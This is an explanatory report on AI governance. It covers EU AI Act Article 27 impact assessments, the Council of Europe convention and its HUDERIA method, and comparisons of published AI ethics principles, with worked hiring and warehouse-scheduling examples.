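Systems that manage critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, are exempt from the assessment. Ordinary private employers are also exempt, even though recruitment is on the high-risk list. A supermarket chain can therefore use AI to choose between 50,000 applicants without an assessment, while a small town council has to carry one out to use the same tool on 40 applicants.

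The European Commission's *Article 27* places the duty before deployment. The assessment has six parts:

1. how the organisation will use the system in its own work
2. for how long and how often it will do so
3. which kinds of people and groups the system is likely to affect
4. which specific harms they risk, given what the developer has disclosed
5. how people will oversee the system
6. what the organisation will do if the harms occur, including how it will handle complaints.

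The organisation reports the results to the national authority that supervises AI products, but does not need its approval. Most public authorities must also enter a summary in a public EU database, though the police and migration authorities are exempt. None of the six parts requires the organisation to compare the system with an alternative, show that anyone benefits or give up a system that does badly. An honest assessment that describes a serious harm and a complaints form could therefore still meet the requirements of Article 27. Other laws might forbid the system, and the assessment would at least give a court or regulator a written record of what the organisation knew.

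Enforcement is also uncertain. The Act sets maximum fines for breaches of many duties, including other deployer duties, but not for breaches of Article 27, so in most cases each member state decides the penalty. Under the 2026 amendments, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as national equality bodies, can ask the supervisory authority for the documents they need.

The amendments also let organisations reuse parts of the data protection assessment that EU privacy law often requires. This is sensible where the two assessments overlap, but the digital rights network EDRi and eight other groups worry that some organisations will write only the data protection part. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) points out that automation itself can affect rights, however personal data is handled. A benefits office could protect its claimants' data perfectly and still leave them unable to discuss a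 refusal with a person. A 2020 report by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights gives this worry some support. The agency interviewed about a hundred people, mostly officials and company staff who worked with AI, and found that their assessments focused on technical matters and data protection and rarely considered other rights.

### When the duty applies

Article 27 should have applied from 2 August 2026. The amendments, which Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026) dates to 27 July, postponed it by 16 months. The start now depends on the user and on when the developer first sold the system:

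| User and system | When Article 27 applies |
|---|---|
| Town council, system first sold on or after 2 December 2027 | Before first use |
| Town council, system first sold earlier | By 2 August 2030 |
| Bank, system first sold earlier | Only after a significant change to its design |

For the older systems, the date of the first sale anywhere in the EU applies to every later copy. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system in 2029 will not have to carry out an assessment if another bank bought the same version in November 2027. EDRi argues that this gives developers a reason to release products before the deadline.

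Lawmakers justified the delay by explaining that technical standards were late and that many member states had not set up their supervisory authorities. These are good reasons to postpone the developers' technical duties but weaker reasons to postpone Article 27, since a council does not need a European standard to describe how it hires people. It does need information from the developer, however, and the developer's duty to provide it starts on the same delayed date.

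### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on AI, opened for signature in September 2024, requires states to ensure that activities throughout the life of an AI system are fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This wording is stronger than "a high level of protection", but the convention leaves states a lot of freedom in applying it.

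The most important choice concerns companies. The text published by the Council of the European Union obliges each state to apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, the state must "address risks and impacts" and declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking other appropriate measures. Norway has chosen to apply the principles and Ukraine to take other measures, according to the Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU will apply the principles to companies through the AI Act, so for high-risk systems this part of its commitment largely depends on duties that start in December 2027.

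States do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still comply with international human rights law. National defence is outside the convention altogether. If an intelligence service used AI to choose whose messages to read, a person under surveillance might have no claim under the convention but could still rely on the older European Convention on Human Rights.

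By 23 October 2026 the Framework Convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom, but only the EU had ratified it. The convention enters into force three to four months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least four more ratifications are needed, three of them from member states. In its notice of Albania's signature, the Council of Europe (2026) calls the convention the first legally binding international treaty of its kind, but it does not bind anyone yet. When it does, states will report to a conference of the parties, and no new court will enforce it.

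### HUDERIA step by step

In November 2024 the Council of Europe's committee on AI adopted a method for the risk assessments that the convention requires. Its name, HUDERIA, comes from "human rights, democracy and the rule of law impact assessment". States can use another method if they prefer. A city council that wanted software to shortlist job applicants would go through four stages:

1. **Context-based risk analysis.** The council describes what the tool is for, how its developer built it and where the data came from. It lists the rights that the tool could affect, such as equality and privacy, and decides how thorough the rest of the assessment should be. For a spell-checker, it could probably stop here.
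2. **Stakeholder engagement.** Staff work out who could gain or lose, and consult them. They would talk to trade unions, past applicants and groups that represent minorities, and not only to the recruitment department.
3. **Risk and impact assessment.** For each possible harm, the council estimates how serious it would be, how many people it would affect, how far the council could reverse it and how likely it is. An unfair rejection is fairly serious and may be hard to reverse once someone else has the job.
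4. **Mitigation plan.** The council tries first to avoid each harm, then to reduce it, and finally to put it right or compensate the people affected. It also makes sure that applicants can complain.

The council then repeats the assessment as the tool or its use changes. This procedure is more demanding than Article 27, which does not require consultation. Like the IEEE's well-being assessment, it starts with the people affected, but it assesses harms to rights, whereas the IEEE method also measures whether people are better off.

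### Why saving everyone's time is not enough

Suppose the council receives 1,000 applications for jobs as accountants, 200 of them from members of an ethnic minority. The tool saves every applicant two hours of filling in forms and saves the council's staff 300 hours, or 2,300 hours in total. It shortlists 30 per cent of the majority but only 18 per cent of the minority, a ratio of 0.6. The council also tries a revised version:

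| Applicants | Number | Shortlisted by the first version | Shortlisted by the revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 800 | 240 (30%) | 228 (28.5%) |
| Minority | 200 | 36 (18%) | 48 (24%) |
| All | 1,000 | 276 (27.6%) | 276 (27.6%) |

On average, people are clearly better off with the first version than with no tool, and each group saves the same amount of time per person. At the overall rate of 27.6 per cent, about 55 minority applicants would have reached the shortlist, 19 more than did. Each place they lost went to someone else. If every place has the same value, these gains and losses cancel out, so average welfare would be the same however unequally the tool treated the two groups. Saving more time would not help the 19 applicants either.

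A rights assessment starts from the gap, which the council can detect only by recording applicants' ethnic origin. EU privacy law normally restricts the use of such data, but the 2026 amendments allow organisations that use high-risk AI to process it when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. EDRi fears that this exception will make the use of sensitive data routine, though the council could not calculate the ratio without such data.

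The next step is to check whether the gap could be due to chance. If the tool treated both groups alike, a gap of 12 percentage points or more would occur less than once in 1,000 rounds of this size. US regulators have long used a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 deserves investigation. EU law has no fixed figure. Its 2000 directive on racial equality prohibits an apparently neutral practice that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can show that the practice serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

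Hiring competent accountants is a legitimate aim. Suppose the council finds that the tool deducts points for degrees from unfamiliar universities, most of them abroad, although the professional body recognises those degrees. The deduction is then a poor measure of competence, so it is hardly an appropriate means. It is also unnecessary, because the revised version does not consider the university's name and still produces a shortlist of 276 equally qualified people. It saves staff 260 hours instead of 300, which is a small loss. The council should therefore reject the first version and offer the applicants it wrongly excluded another chance.

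The ratio for the revised version is 0.84. A gap of this size would arise by chance in about one round in five, so the council should keep checking but has no strong evidence of discrimination. A low ratio would not prove discrimination by itself. If the first version had rejected people only because they lacked a licence that accountants legally need, the council could probably have justified a ratio of 0.6.

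The supermarket chain would break the same discrimination law if it used the first version, because the directive also covers private employers. But Article 27 does not require the chain to look for the gap, so a rejected applicant might have to discover it.

### Assessments in practice

No organisation has yet had to complete an assessment under Article 27, so the best evidence comes from earlier cases. In February 2020 a court in The Hague examined SyRI, a system that combined Dutch government databases to identify people who might commit welfare fraud. The court accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim, but the government had not disclosed how the system calculated risk, so neither the court nor the people affected could check it for discrimination. The court found that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, and the government stopped using the system. The court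 ruled without measuring how much fraud SyRI had prevented or how many people it had wrongly flagged.

Amsterdam tried to do better with a system that chose which welfare applications to investigate. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw described the project in a joint 2025 investigation. The city consulted a council of welfare recipients, which opposed the system. It also tested for bias and found that an early version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others. The developers corrected this by reweighting the training data, but in a live pilot in 2023 the system wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead. It also did no better than caseworkers, and the city abandoned it.

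Both cases are evidence that a rights assessment can stop a system. In The Hague it took a lawsuit, while Amsterdam stopped voluntarily after finding that its system was unfair and not very useful. A system that saves a lot of money but is still unfair would be a harder test. Amsterdam's experience is also a good reason to repeat the assessment in live use, as HUDERIA recommends. Article 27 requires an organisation to update its assessment if it considers that one of the six parts has changed, but the organisation could easily miss a new bias if nobody is measuring bias.

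### Are rights the right basis?

One objection to basing AI ethics on human rights is that international human rights law mainly binds states, while companies build most AI. Lorna McGregor, Daragh Murray and Vivian Ng (2019) answer in *International Human Rights Law as a Framework for Algorithmic Accountability* that this law can cover several actors with different kinds of responsibility. Companies have their own responsibility under the UN's Guiding Principles, in addition to the state's duty to protect. They also argue that the framework applies from a system's conception to its use, so it can rule out a bad project before it harms anyone.

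The hiring example supports this answer, because the racial equality directive led governments to turn a human right into a duty for private employers. The answer depends on governments doing the same for AI, but the Framework Convention lets them choose weaker measures for companies. EDRi also notes that European companies can still export systems banned in the EU.

Critics also object that rights belong to individuals, while some of AI's harms are spread across a whole society. If a recommendation system makes ten million voters trust honest election results slightly less, the damage to democracy could be serious even though no single voter could prove a violation. In *Beyond a Human Rights-Based Approach to AI Governance* (2021), Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar who coordinated the expert group's work for the Commission, rejects the charge that human rights are too individualistic. But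 in another paper that year, *Beyond the Individual*, she accepts that remedies for individuals often fail to address what she calls societal harm. She proposes borrowing from environmental law, with public impact assessments, independent monitoring, and rights to information and access to the courts for people who cannot show they were personally harmed.

A 2024 climate case has since shown that human rights courts can move in this direction. The European Court of Human Rights found that Switzerland had violated the rights of older women by doing too little about climate change. It allowed an association of more than 2,000 women to bring the case, but rejected the complaints of four individual members because they had not shown that they were seriously enough affected. An association of voters might bring a similar case over AI, though the court stressed that climate change was a special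 case. The Framework Convention also protects democracy and the rule of law directly, and HUDERIA assessors have to consider both. This partly answers the objection, but a council can count rejected applicants much more easily than it can measure trust in elections.

A third objection is that rights only set a minimum. A government could respect every right and still use AI for nothing worthwhile. The 2019 experts largely accepted this. In a passage quoted by Access Now, they wrote that once the law is satisfied, ethical reflection can still help identify "what we should do rather than what we (currently) can do". In *AI Governance by Human Rights-Centred Design, Deliberation and Oversight*, Karen Yeung, Andrew Howes and Ganna Pogrebna (2020) argue for giving rights a larger role. They want designers to consider human rights at every stage, so that rights influence what people build as well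 as what regulators forbid.

International law supports this more ambitious view to some extent. The 1966 covenant on economic, social and cultural rights includes everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. A government could cite that right as a reason to bring AI tutors to poor schools. But the European procedures are mostly designed to identify harm. The city council could satisfy both Article 27 and HUDERIA by returning from hiring software to paper forms, and neither assessment would include the two hours each applicant lost as a result.

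## How the criteria agree and differ

Besides UNESCO, the OECD and the European institutions, hundreds of organisations have published AI principles. Since 2018, researchers have tried to measure how much these documents agree, mostly by counting the principles in them.

### The early counts

The best-known count of AI ethics principles, by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), is partly out of date because they stopped searching in April 2019, a month before the OECD Recommendation and the Beijing AI Principles came out. They had found 84 documents, including the Asilomar list, the OpenAI Charter and Google's principles, but none from a national body in Africa or South America. They counted two versions of *Ethically Aligned Design* separately. Two reviewers independently labelled passages in the documents, and the team grouped the labels into 11 principles.

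No principle appeared in all 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues reviewed. Transparency appeared in 73, non-maleficence in 60 and beneficence in 41. They concluded that people in AI put preventing harm ahead of promoting good, and attributed this partly to a general human tendency to give more weight to bad things.

The gap is weaker evidence of priorities than it looks, because the labels for non-maleficence were broader than those for beneficence. They included safety, security and protection, so a company's promise of secure servers could count. The labels for beneficence included well-being and the common good, but the researchers counted inclusion and the distribution of benefits under justice. A document that called only for sharing AI's gains fairly might therefore not count as beneficence. The totals also imply that at least 17 of the 84 documents contained both principles.

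Jobin and colleagues found that documents that promised to do good rarely defined what that meant. The exceptions mentioned aims as different as economic prosperity, peace and happiness, and the augmentation of human senses. Companies tended to name their customers as the beneficiaries, and one document treated customer demand as proof of benefit. Other drafters named society, "humanity", as many people as possible, the planet or "all sentient creatures".

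*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) compared 36 prominent documents and sorted 47 principles into eight themes. Of these documents, 23 referred to human rights, but only five used them as their overall framework. In a Council of Europe (2020) review of soft law, nearly half of the documents neither recommended promoting human rights nor warned against violating them.

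In the 2020 study, 88 per cent of private companies' documents referred to human rights, compared with 46 per cent of governments'. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2022) repeat these figures in *Worldwide AI Ethics* and find the difference surprising, because companies can only make suggestions, whereas governments can make law. One possible explanation is that a company risks little by referring to human rights, while a government may give its critics an argument against its own policies. But these percentages represent 7 of 8 company documents and 6 of 13 government ones. If both groups were equally likely to mention human rights, companies would still lead by at least this much about 7 per cent of the time.

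### Larger collections and different totals

Later researchers collected more documents, but their results are no easier to compare. Corrêa and colleagues gathered 200, of which 98 per cent contained soft law and only 4.5 per cent proposed binding rules. Ten researchers read the documents, and one person then reclassified them all for consistency, using a single category for beneficence and non-maleficence. That category appeared in 74 per cent of the Asian documents and 34.4 per cent of the American ones, but the figures don't show how much of the difference comes from promoting benefit and how much from preventing harm.

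The American figure is surprisingly low. If Jobin and colleagues had merged their two principles in the same way, at least 60 of their 84 documents, or 71 per cent, would have qualified. The most likely explanation is that Corrêa and colleagues moved safety and security into a category with reliability, so a promise of secure servers counted there. Of all their documents, 78 per cent mentioned that category.

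In *Mapping AI Ethics* (2024), Gornet, Delarue and colleagues used software to search 436 documents in English. Using keywords from the 2019 study, they found beneficence or non-maleficence in 83 documents, or 19 per cent. These totals understate what drafters discuss. The filter put 106 documents under privacy, for example, although the word occurs in 305. The share of documents counted under fairness was 18 per cent with the 2019 keywords, 48 per cent with the researchers' own keywords, and 72 per cent when any use of "fair" or "fairness" was counted.

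The newest comparison appears to find much more agreement. *Ethics Without Teeth?* (2026) covers 45 national declarations and nine from international bodies, all published between 2017 and 2025, and reports "universal adoption" of societal well-being. It counts a principle as universal if more than half of the declarations in each of four regions include it. Societal well-being was missing from a quarter of the declarations in Europe and in the Americas. Privacy also counted as universal, although only half of the European declarations included it. One researcher did all the coding, and grouped "do no harm" with beneficence and social benefits under societal and environmental well-being.

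Suppose a company publishes a single principle, "Our AI must do no harm". Jobin and colleagues would have recorded it as non-maleficence but not as beneficence. Corrêa and colleagues would have recorded it under their category that combines the two. In the 2026 study, the company would probably count as a supporter of societal well-being, even though it has not promised to improve anyone's life.

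Reviews of these reviews have the same difficulty. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) compared ten studies, which covered between 6 and 200 documents each and listed between 3 and 10 main principles. Only two of the ten list beneficence by name. One of the others had fixed its four principles in advance, so it couldn't have found beneficence however often it appeared. Papademas and colleagues then combined humanity, beneficence and sustainability into a broader category, which was among the most frequent.

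The counts are more useful for finding gaps than for ranking principles. *Consensus and Gaps in AI Ethics*, a preprint that probably uses the same 200 documents as Corrêa and colleagues, found children's rights in 6 per cent of documents, labour rights in 19.5 per cent and sustainability in 22 per cent. A different coding scheme would change these figures, but only a very different one would show labour rights to be a common concern.

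### One word for several goals

Even a perfect count would show only that drafters use the same word, not that they mean the same thing by it. *Ethics Without Teeth?* contrasts the Montreal Declaration, in which well-being means better health and living conditions, with Australia's framework, under which AI should bring a "net benefit". A system that gives one person asthma and saves a thousand people an hour each could meet the Australian criterion and fail the Montreal one. Corrêa and colleagues found a similar difference in documents on human-centred AI. One group of drafters wanted technology that is good for "the people", whereas IBM told designers in its guide to follow the values of "your user group". IBM's criterion could leave out people affected by a system, such as tenants screened by a landlord's AI, because the landlord is the user.

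In *What does it mean to be good?*, Stenson objects to the phrase "AI for good" because it assumes we already know what a good outcome is and how to reach it. People with opposite views of what a good outcome is can all support the phrase.

Drafters also leave out who should act. *Hidden Agents, Explicit Obligations* (2025) examined 6,935 statements in 87 guidelines and identified 11 kinds of agent, most often the organisations that deploy AI, its developers and AI systems themselves. In the great majority of cases, the guidelines only implied that developers and deployers were responsible. For example, the grammatical subject of the Asilomar principle on shared benefit is "AI technologies", so two companies can both accept the principle while each believes the other has to act on it.

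The Montreal Declaration, which the Université de Montréal launched in 2018 after public workshops, has the widest group of beneficiaries of any document here. Its first principle calls for AI to increase the well-being of "all sentient beings", meaning every creature that can feel. If a poultry company used AI to adjust the lighting in its sheds so that its chickens grew faster, the chickens' legs might hurt as a result, while chicken became cheaper and no person was worse off. An assessor who looked only at human well-being would have no objection, and UNESCO's concern for ecosystems may not extend to chickens in a shed. Under the Montreal principle, the birds' pain counts directly. The declaration does not say how much it should count against cheaper food, and an assessor could not use a survey to measure the birds' well-being.

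### The documents side by side

The table compares the main documents by the features that make the most difference to a decision.

| Document | Who should benefit | Main verb | Who should act | Goal or constraint | Measure | Rule for conflicts | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar | As many people as possible; all humanity | should | Often unstated | Goal | None | None | None |
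| OpenAI Charter | All of humanity | commit | OpenAI | Goal, with a limit on harm and undue power | None | Duty to humanity comes first | Two attorneys general, on control and safety |
| Google | Everyone, added together | proceed if | Google | Goal | Benefits against risks | Benefits must substantially outweigh risks | Google itself |
| ACM Code | The public | should | Each professional | Duty | None | Priority for the less advantaged | Expulsion from ACM |
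| IEEE handbook | People, and nature | shall | Makers of AI | Goal, with rights as a floor | Well-being indicators | Rights come first | None |
| OECD | People and the planet | should | Everyone involved or affected | Mostly goal | Mainly policies and capacity | None | Reports to member states |
| China, 2019 | Humankind | should | Everyone who develops AI | Goal, with a premise | None | Rights and social security are the premise | Ethics reviews under later rules |
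| New Delhi | Citizens of all countries | take note, recognise | Governments | Goal | None | None | None |
| UNESCO | People, societies and ecosystems | must for rights, should for quality of life | Mainly states | Both | Voluntary assessments | Human rights take precedence | None |
| EU AI Act | People at risk of harm | shall | Developers and users of AI | Mostly constraint | Risk assessments | Bans, then acceptable risk | Fines for many breaches |
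| Council of Europe | Holders of human rights | shall | States | Constraint | HUDERIA, optional | Human rights law | Not yet in force |
| Montreal | All sentient beings | must | Often unstated | Goal | None | No fixed ranking | None |

Documents that are supposed to benefit more people tend to have weaker enforcement. Nobody can enforce the Montreal or Asilomar principles, while the AI Act, which is backed by fines, mostly protects people from specific harms. This is understandable because a regulator can penalise a company more easily for skipping a test than for failing to improve life on earth. OpenAI is a partial exception because two attorneys general have reviewed its mission.

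The difference between goals and constraints is also less clear than the table suggests. *Between Duty and Discipline* (Hasib and Eko, 2026) compares the AI Act with the United Nations report *Governing AI for Humanity*. Both documents make strong commitments to dignity, autonomy and rights but rely on classification and statistical risk assessment to carry them out, which Hasib and Eko call a paradox. Some of this reliance is unavoidable, because an inspector with ten thousand systems to check has to decide which are most likely to do harm. But a regulator that accepts a low enough risk of violating someone's dignity is no longer treating dignity as a strict limit.

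### A scheduling tool for a warehouse

Suppose a private company uses AI to plan the shifts of 400 warehouse workers. Output rises by 8 per cent, and a comparison with similar warehouses shows that the following changes in job satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, are due to the tool:

| Workers | Number | Satisfaction before | Satisfaction after | Notice of shifts before | Notice of shifts after |
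|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 300 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 14 days | 14 days |
| Night | 100 | 5.6 | 5.1 | 14 days | 3 days |
| All | 400 | 6.2 | 6.3 | | |

A hundred of the 400 workers, spread across both shifts, belong to a trade union. Before the change, 24 per cent of everyone's shifts fell on weekends. Now the figure is 36 per cent for union members and 20 per cent for the others. The tool has no data on membership, but it gives better shifts to people who accept last-minute changes, and the union advises its members to refuse such changes.

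**"Overall" and "increased".** Under Google's test, the company adds up all the gains and losses. Suppose the extra output is worth €1.2 million a year. Night workers would each want €3,000 a year to accept three days' notice, and union members €1,000 to accept the weekends, for a total loss of €400,000. The benefits are three times as large, so the tool probably passes. It also meets the IEEE criterion of increased human well-being if the company looks only at the average, which has risen by 0.1. Someone who followed the whole handbook would reach a different verdict, because it puts human rights before well-being and gives the people affected a say in what well-being means.

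The day workers are a large majority, so the tool does quite well under Asilomar's principle 14, which favours benefiting as many people as possible. It does badly if AI has to benefit everyone, because the night workers are worse off. It also does badly under the Montreal Declaration if "all sentient beings" means each of them. The declaration also mentions working conditions and stress, which are relevant here, though it tolerates some ill-being that makes greater well-being possible. The OpenAI Charter would not settle the matter even if it covered ordinary software as well as AGI, because humanity as a whole is hardly affected by what happens to a hundred people in one warehouse and may gain slightly from cheaper deliveries.

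An engineer who follows the ACM Code should give priority to the night workers, who were already the less satisfied group. She should ask for a change to the tool, or at least report the problem. Whether the union members should also get priority depends on whether they count as less advantaged, and some of them may be the best-paid people in the building.

Under the OECD's criterion, the tool contributes to growth, but that growth is hard to call inclusive. The gap in satisfaction between day and night workers has doubled from 0.8 to 1.6 points, and the company may be keeping the whole €1.2 million. However, the OECD lists reducing inequalities only as an example, so the company could point to another outcome. The tool could also meet the Chinese goal of common well-being, since a more productive warehouse serves many households. That goal is premised on respect for people's rights and interests,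 so the answer depends on which rights the law gives these workers. The New Delhi Declaration mostly concerns access, and its signatories might be pleased if a warehouse in a poorer country could afford the same tool.

Under the UNESCO Recommendation, union members' worse weekend shifts are the more serious problem. The Universal Declaration and both 1966 covenants give everyone the right to form and join trade unions, and a company that penalises members, even indirectly, makes this right harder to exercise. Because human rights "must" be respected, an 8 per cent rise in output does not excuse a violation. To justify the shifts, the company would have to show that it needs to reward last-minute flexibility with free weekends.

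The night workers have a weaker case under the same text. International law recognises a right to fair working conditions, including rest and reasonable hours, but three days' notice doesn't obviously violate it. Their other argument is that AI should improve people's quality of life. The gains of 300 day workers satisfy the final wording, "human beings", but not the "every human being" of the 2020 drafts.

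The AI Act treats software that assigns work based on people's individual behaviour as high-risk. But the warehouse, like the supermarket chain, is exempt from the rights assessment in Article 27 because it provides no public services. Once the high-risk rules apply, it will have to tell the workers and their representatives about the tool before using it, which at least gives the union a chance to object. In the EU, the night workers' best protection is probably an ordinary labour law, a 2019 directive that entitles people with unpredictable hours to reasonable notice. Any protection under the Council of Europe's convention would depend on what the workers' state chose to do about private companies.

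The documents differ over which harm matters and whether the tool is acceptable. The rights-based texts give the union members the stronger claim. The ACM Code favours the night workers, as does any well-being survey that reports them separately. Google's test counts both harms but finds that the benefits outweigh them.

### A better version of the tool

Suppose the supplier offers a revised version that gives everyone 14 days' notice and ignores who has accepted last-minute changes. Output rises by 5 per cent instead of 8. Day workers gain 0.2 points of satisfaction, night workers gain none, and everyone again works the same share of weekends.

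The revised version removes most of the disagreement. It raises average satisfaction by 0.15 points, more than the original version does, so a company that follows the IEEE handbook should switch to it. The ACM engineer would recommend it because the least satisfied group no longer loses. Under UNESCO's text, the original version is now very hard to defend, because the company can get most of the extra output without putting union members at a disadvantage. Some of the 400 workers still don't benefit from the revised version, but it makes none of them worse off.

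Two criteria still allow the original version. Under a strict headcount, the versions tie, since the same 300 workers gain satisfaction from each. In money, the original brings a net benefit of €800,000 (the extra output minus the losses), and the revised version brings €750,000. Both pass Google's test, but a manager who wanted the largest total would keep the original. That result could easily change if the manager also put a price on the day workers' satisfaction, or if the night workers wanted slightly more than €3,000 each.

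## Are the criteria too vague to guide anyone?

Most of the verdicts on the warehouse tool depended on choices that the drafters had left to the reader, such as whether "increased well-being" means higher average well-being or an improvement for each worker. Critics conclude from such gaps that the criteria are too vague to guide anyone, and Munn (2022) puts this most bluntly in *The uselessness of AI ethics*. Between them, these critics make at least four different complaints, and a defence that answers one may not answer the others.

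### A goal that nobody can fail

The simplest complaint is that the criteria can't guide developers because no result would count as failing them. To recognise a failure, people need to know who should be better off, by what measure and by when. "AI should benefit humanity" specifies none of this, so a developer can accept it without changing anything.

Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) argue in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* that most people can accept phrases such as "the benefit of humanity" because these "carry with them few if any real commitments". Their example of a principle that does commit people is a company's pledge not to develop technology for autonomous weapons. Outsiders can hold the company to this pledge, but it matters to only one sector and many people disagree with it. Google's later decision to drop its pledge on weapons supports the contrast,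 because journalists could report that change but nobody could have dated a change in whether the company was socially beneficial.

Even a vague goal like benefiting humanity rules out extreme cases, so the argument that the criteria are too vague to guide anyone goes slightly too far. A machine that poisoned a country's water supply, for example, would fail to benefit humanity by any measure. The goal helps much less when developers choose between two decent designs, which is what they do most days.

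Defenders answer that people game precise targets, as publishers did with Facebook's points for comments. Suppose a job centre has to get 1,000 people into work within a year with the help of an AI adviser. Its staff can meet the target by offering the adviser to recent graduates, most of whom would have found jobs anyway, and ignoring people who have been out of work for years. Managers who remember that the aim was to help unemployed people can see the problem, even though the figures look excellent.

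This reply is a good reason to keep a broad goal alongside numerical measures rather than replace it with a single number, but it doesn't justify having no measures. A job centre without a target could neglect the long-term unemployed just as easily, and nobody would have the figures to prove it. The reply therefore doesn't defend the Asilomar Principles or the OpenAI Charter, which have no measure of benefit.

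### One word, several meanings

Critics also doubt that the people who sign these documents agree with one another. People have different but reasonable ideas of well-being and fairness, and developers who followed those ideas would build different systems. Drafters can get everyone to sign by using the words without choosing between their meanings, so the signatures are not evidence that the signatories agree on what to build.

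In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) calls fairness and dignity "essentially contested concepts", meaning that people interpret them through their own political and philosophical beliefs. The disagreement becomes apparent only when someone tries to apply the concepts. He accepts that ambiguity can help people adapt a principle to its context, but warns that it can also hide a dispute about fundamentals. Whittlestone and colleagues raise a related doubt. They question whether the lists of principles look so similar because their drafters reached the same conclusions independently, or because they read the same papers and built on each other's work.

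Munn's examples concern the environment. Information technology helps people communicate and trade, but its carbon emissions harm other creatures, so the Montreal Declaration's "well-being" could count for or against it. Oil and gas companies promote AI in the name of sustainability. Munn argues that a company can define beneficence to suit a product it has already decided to sell. John P. Nelson adds in "What Do We Want From AI?" (*Issues in Science and Technology*, spring 2026) that people's interests conflict, since what benefits managers often harms workers.

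One reply is that people who disagree on theory can still act together. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) describes how people with sharply different ideas of the good can write a constitution because they all accept abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech". Similarly, the philosopher Jacques Maritain reported in the 1940s that supporters of opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of human rights, on condition that nobody asked them why.

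Sunstein's earlier *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) supports this reply only in part, because it emphasizes particular outcomes. People in a legal dispute often agree on the result and on a narrow reason for it, and when they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, one of Nelson's examples, fits this well. This 2025 US law prohibits sharing explicit images of someone without that person's consent, including images made with AI. A religious conservative, a feminist and a privacy lawyer could all support it without agreeing on what well-being is.

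Shared abstract language can therefore bring rivals into the same discussion, but they can act together only if someone turns that language into decisions they also accept. Courts do this for constitutions, but no court does it for the Asilomar Principles or the New Delhi Declaration.

Nelson would start from values that a society already shares. The policy scholar Barry Bozeman surveyed more than 2,000 US citizens and found that over 90 per cent supported freedom of speech, gender equality and physical safety, and over 80 per cent supported privacy and access to health care. But these values are also abstract, and Americans have argued for decades about how to provide health care. Nelson accepts that people disagree about what such values mean in particular cases, but he hopes that public deliberation and experiments by individual US states will bring them closer to agreement.

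Another defence is that open wording leaves people free to define a good life for themselves, as UNESCO intended in paragraph 14. This answers the complaint when each person can choose separately, because drafters who openly leave the definition to individuals are not hiding a disagreement. A city can let every family decide whether to use an AI tutor, for example. But it can run only one system of traffic lights, which can't follow a separate definition of a good journey for each cyclist and lorry driver on its roads.

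### Opposite decisions from the same text

Hard decisions usually involve a conflict between two of a document's values. If the drafters endorsed both values without ranking them, a manager who approves a system and a colleague who rejects it can both cite the document, and neither has a reason from it to change their mind.

Whittlestone and colleagues take an example from a committee of the UK's House of Lords. The committee held that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial effect on a person's life unless the system can fully explain its decisions. Yet some algorithms diagnose illnesses more accurately than doctors without being able to give such an explanation. A hospital that followed the committee would have to give up that accuracy, while a hospital that put patients' health first would break the rule. The researchers expect four tensions of this kind to be especially important:

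- using personal data to improve services, against privacy and autonomy
- making predictions more accurate, against treating people fairly and equally
- personalising what people see online, against solidarity and citizenship
- automating tasks for convenience, against self-fulfilment and dignity.

Whittlestone and colleagues also distinguish strict trade-offs, in which more of one value always means less of the other, from practical tensions that better technology might remove. A strict trade-off requires a choice, and they want the people affected to take part in it. If the tension is practical, people can also fund research and wait, but waiting can do harm. If a diagnostic system whose results can't be explained would save 40 patients a year, and an equally accurate, explainable one is three years away, a hospital that waits fails to save 120 patients.

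The complaint is weaker against documents that rank their criteria, such as UNESCO's, which puts human rights first. For the others, the best reply is that drafters expect people to work out what the principles require case by case. Beauchamp and Childress never expected their principles of medical ethics to decide a case alone. A hospital might turn respect for autonomy into a rule that patients must consent to surgery. When an unconscious patient arrives, the staff make an exception for emergencies, and that decision guides the next case.

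AI guidelines contain more of this detail than critics tend to suggest. In *Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users*, Ryan and Stahl (2021) extracted practical requirements from 91 guidelines. One is that organisations should clearly identify any tension between a system's performance and its explainability. Another is that organisations in high-stakes fields such as health care and criminal justice should reconsider using systems whose reasoning nobody can follow. But identifying a tension does not resolve it, and Ryan and Stahl did not check whether the requirements were justified or consistent with each other.

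Mittelstadt also argues that people who agree on a principle can still disagree on the rules they derive from it. Ten hospitals that all accept beneficence could write ten different rules on unexplained diagnoses, and each would have to defend its own. Case-by-case specification is therefore a good answer to vagueness only where someone has the job of doing it and justifying the result.

### Why the same words work better in medicine

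Medicine has many people with that job. Mittelstadt finds four differences between medicine and AI development that help explain why principles took hold in one and may not in the other:

| | Medicine | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | Doctors and patients both want the patient to be well, and doctors have a duty to put the patient first | Companies, users and the people affected often want different things, and employees have duties to shareholders |
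| History | Centuries of shared standards | Many disciplines with different traditions |
| Methods | Ethics committees, hospital policies and precedents | Methods for designing with values in mind, tried mostly in universities |
| Accountability | Malpractice law and the loss of a licence | Few sanctions, and usually no licence to lose |

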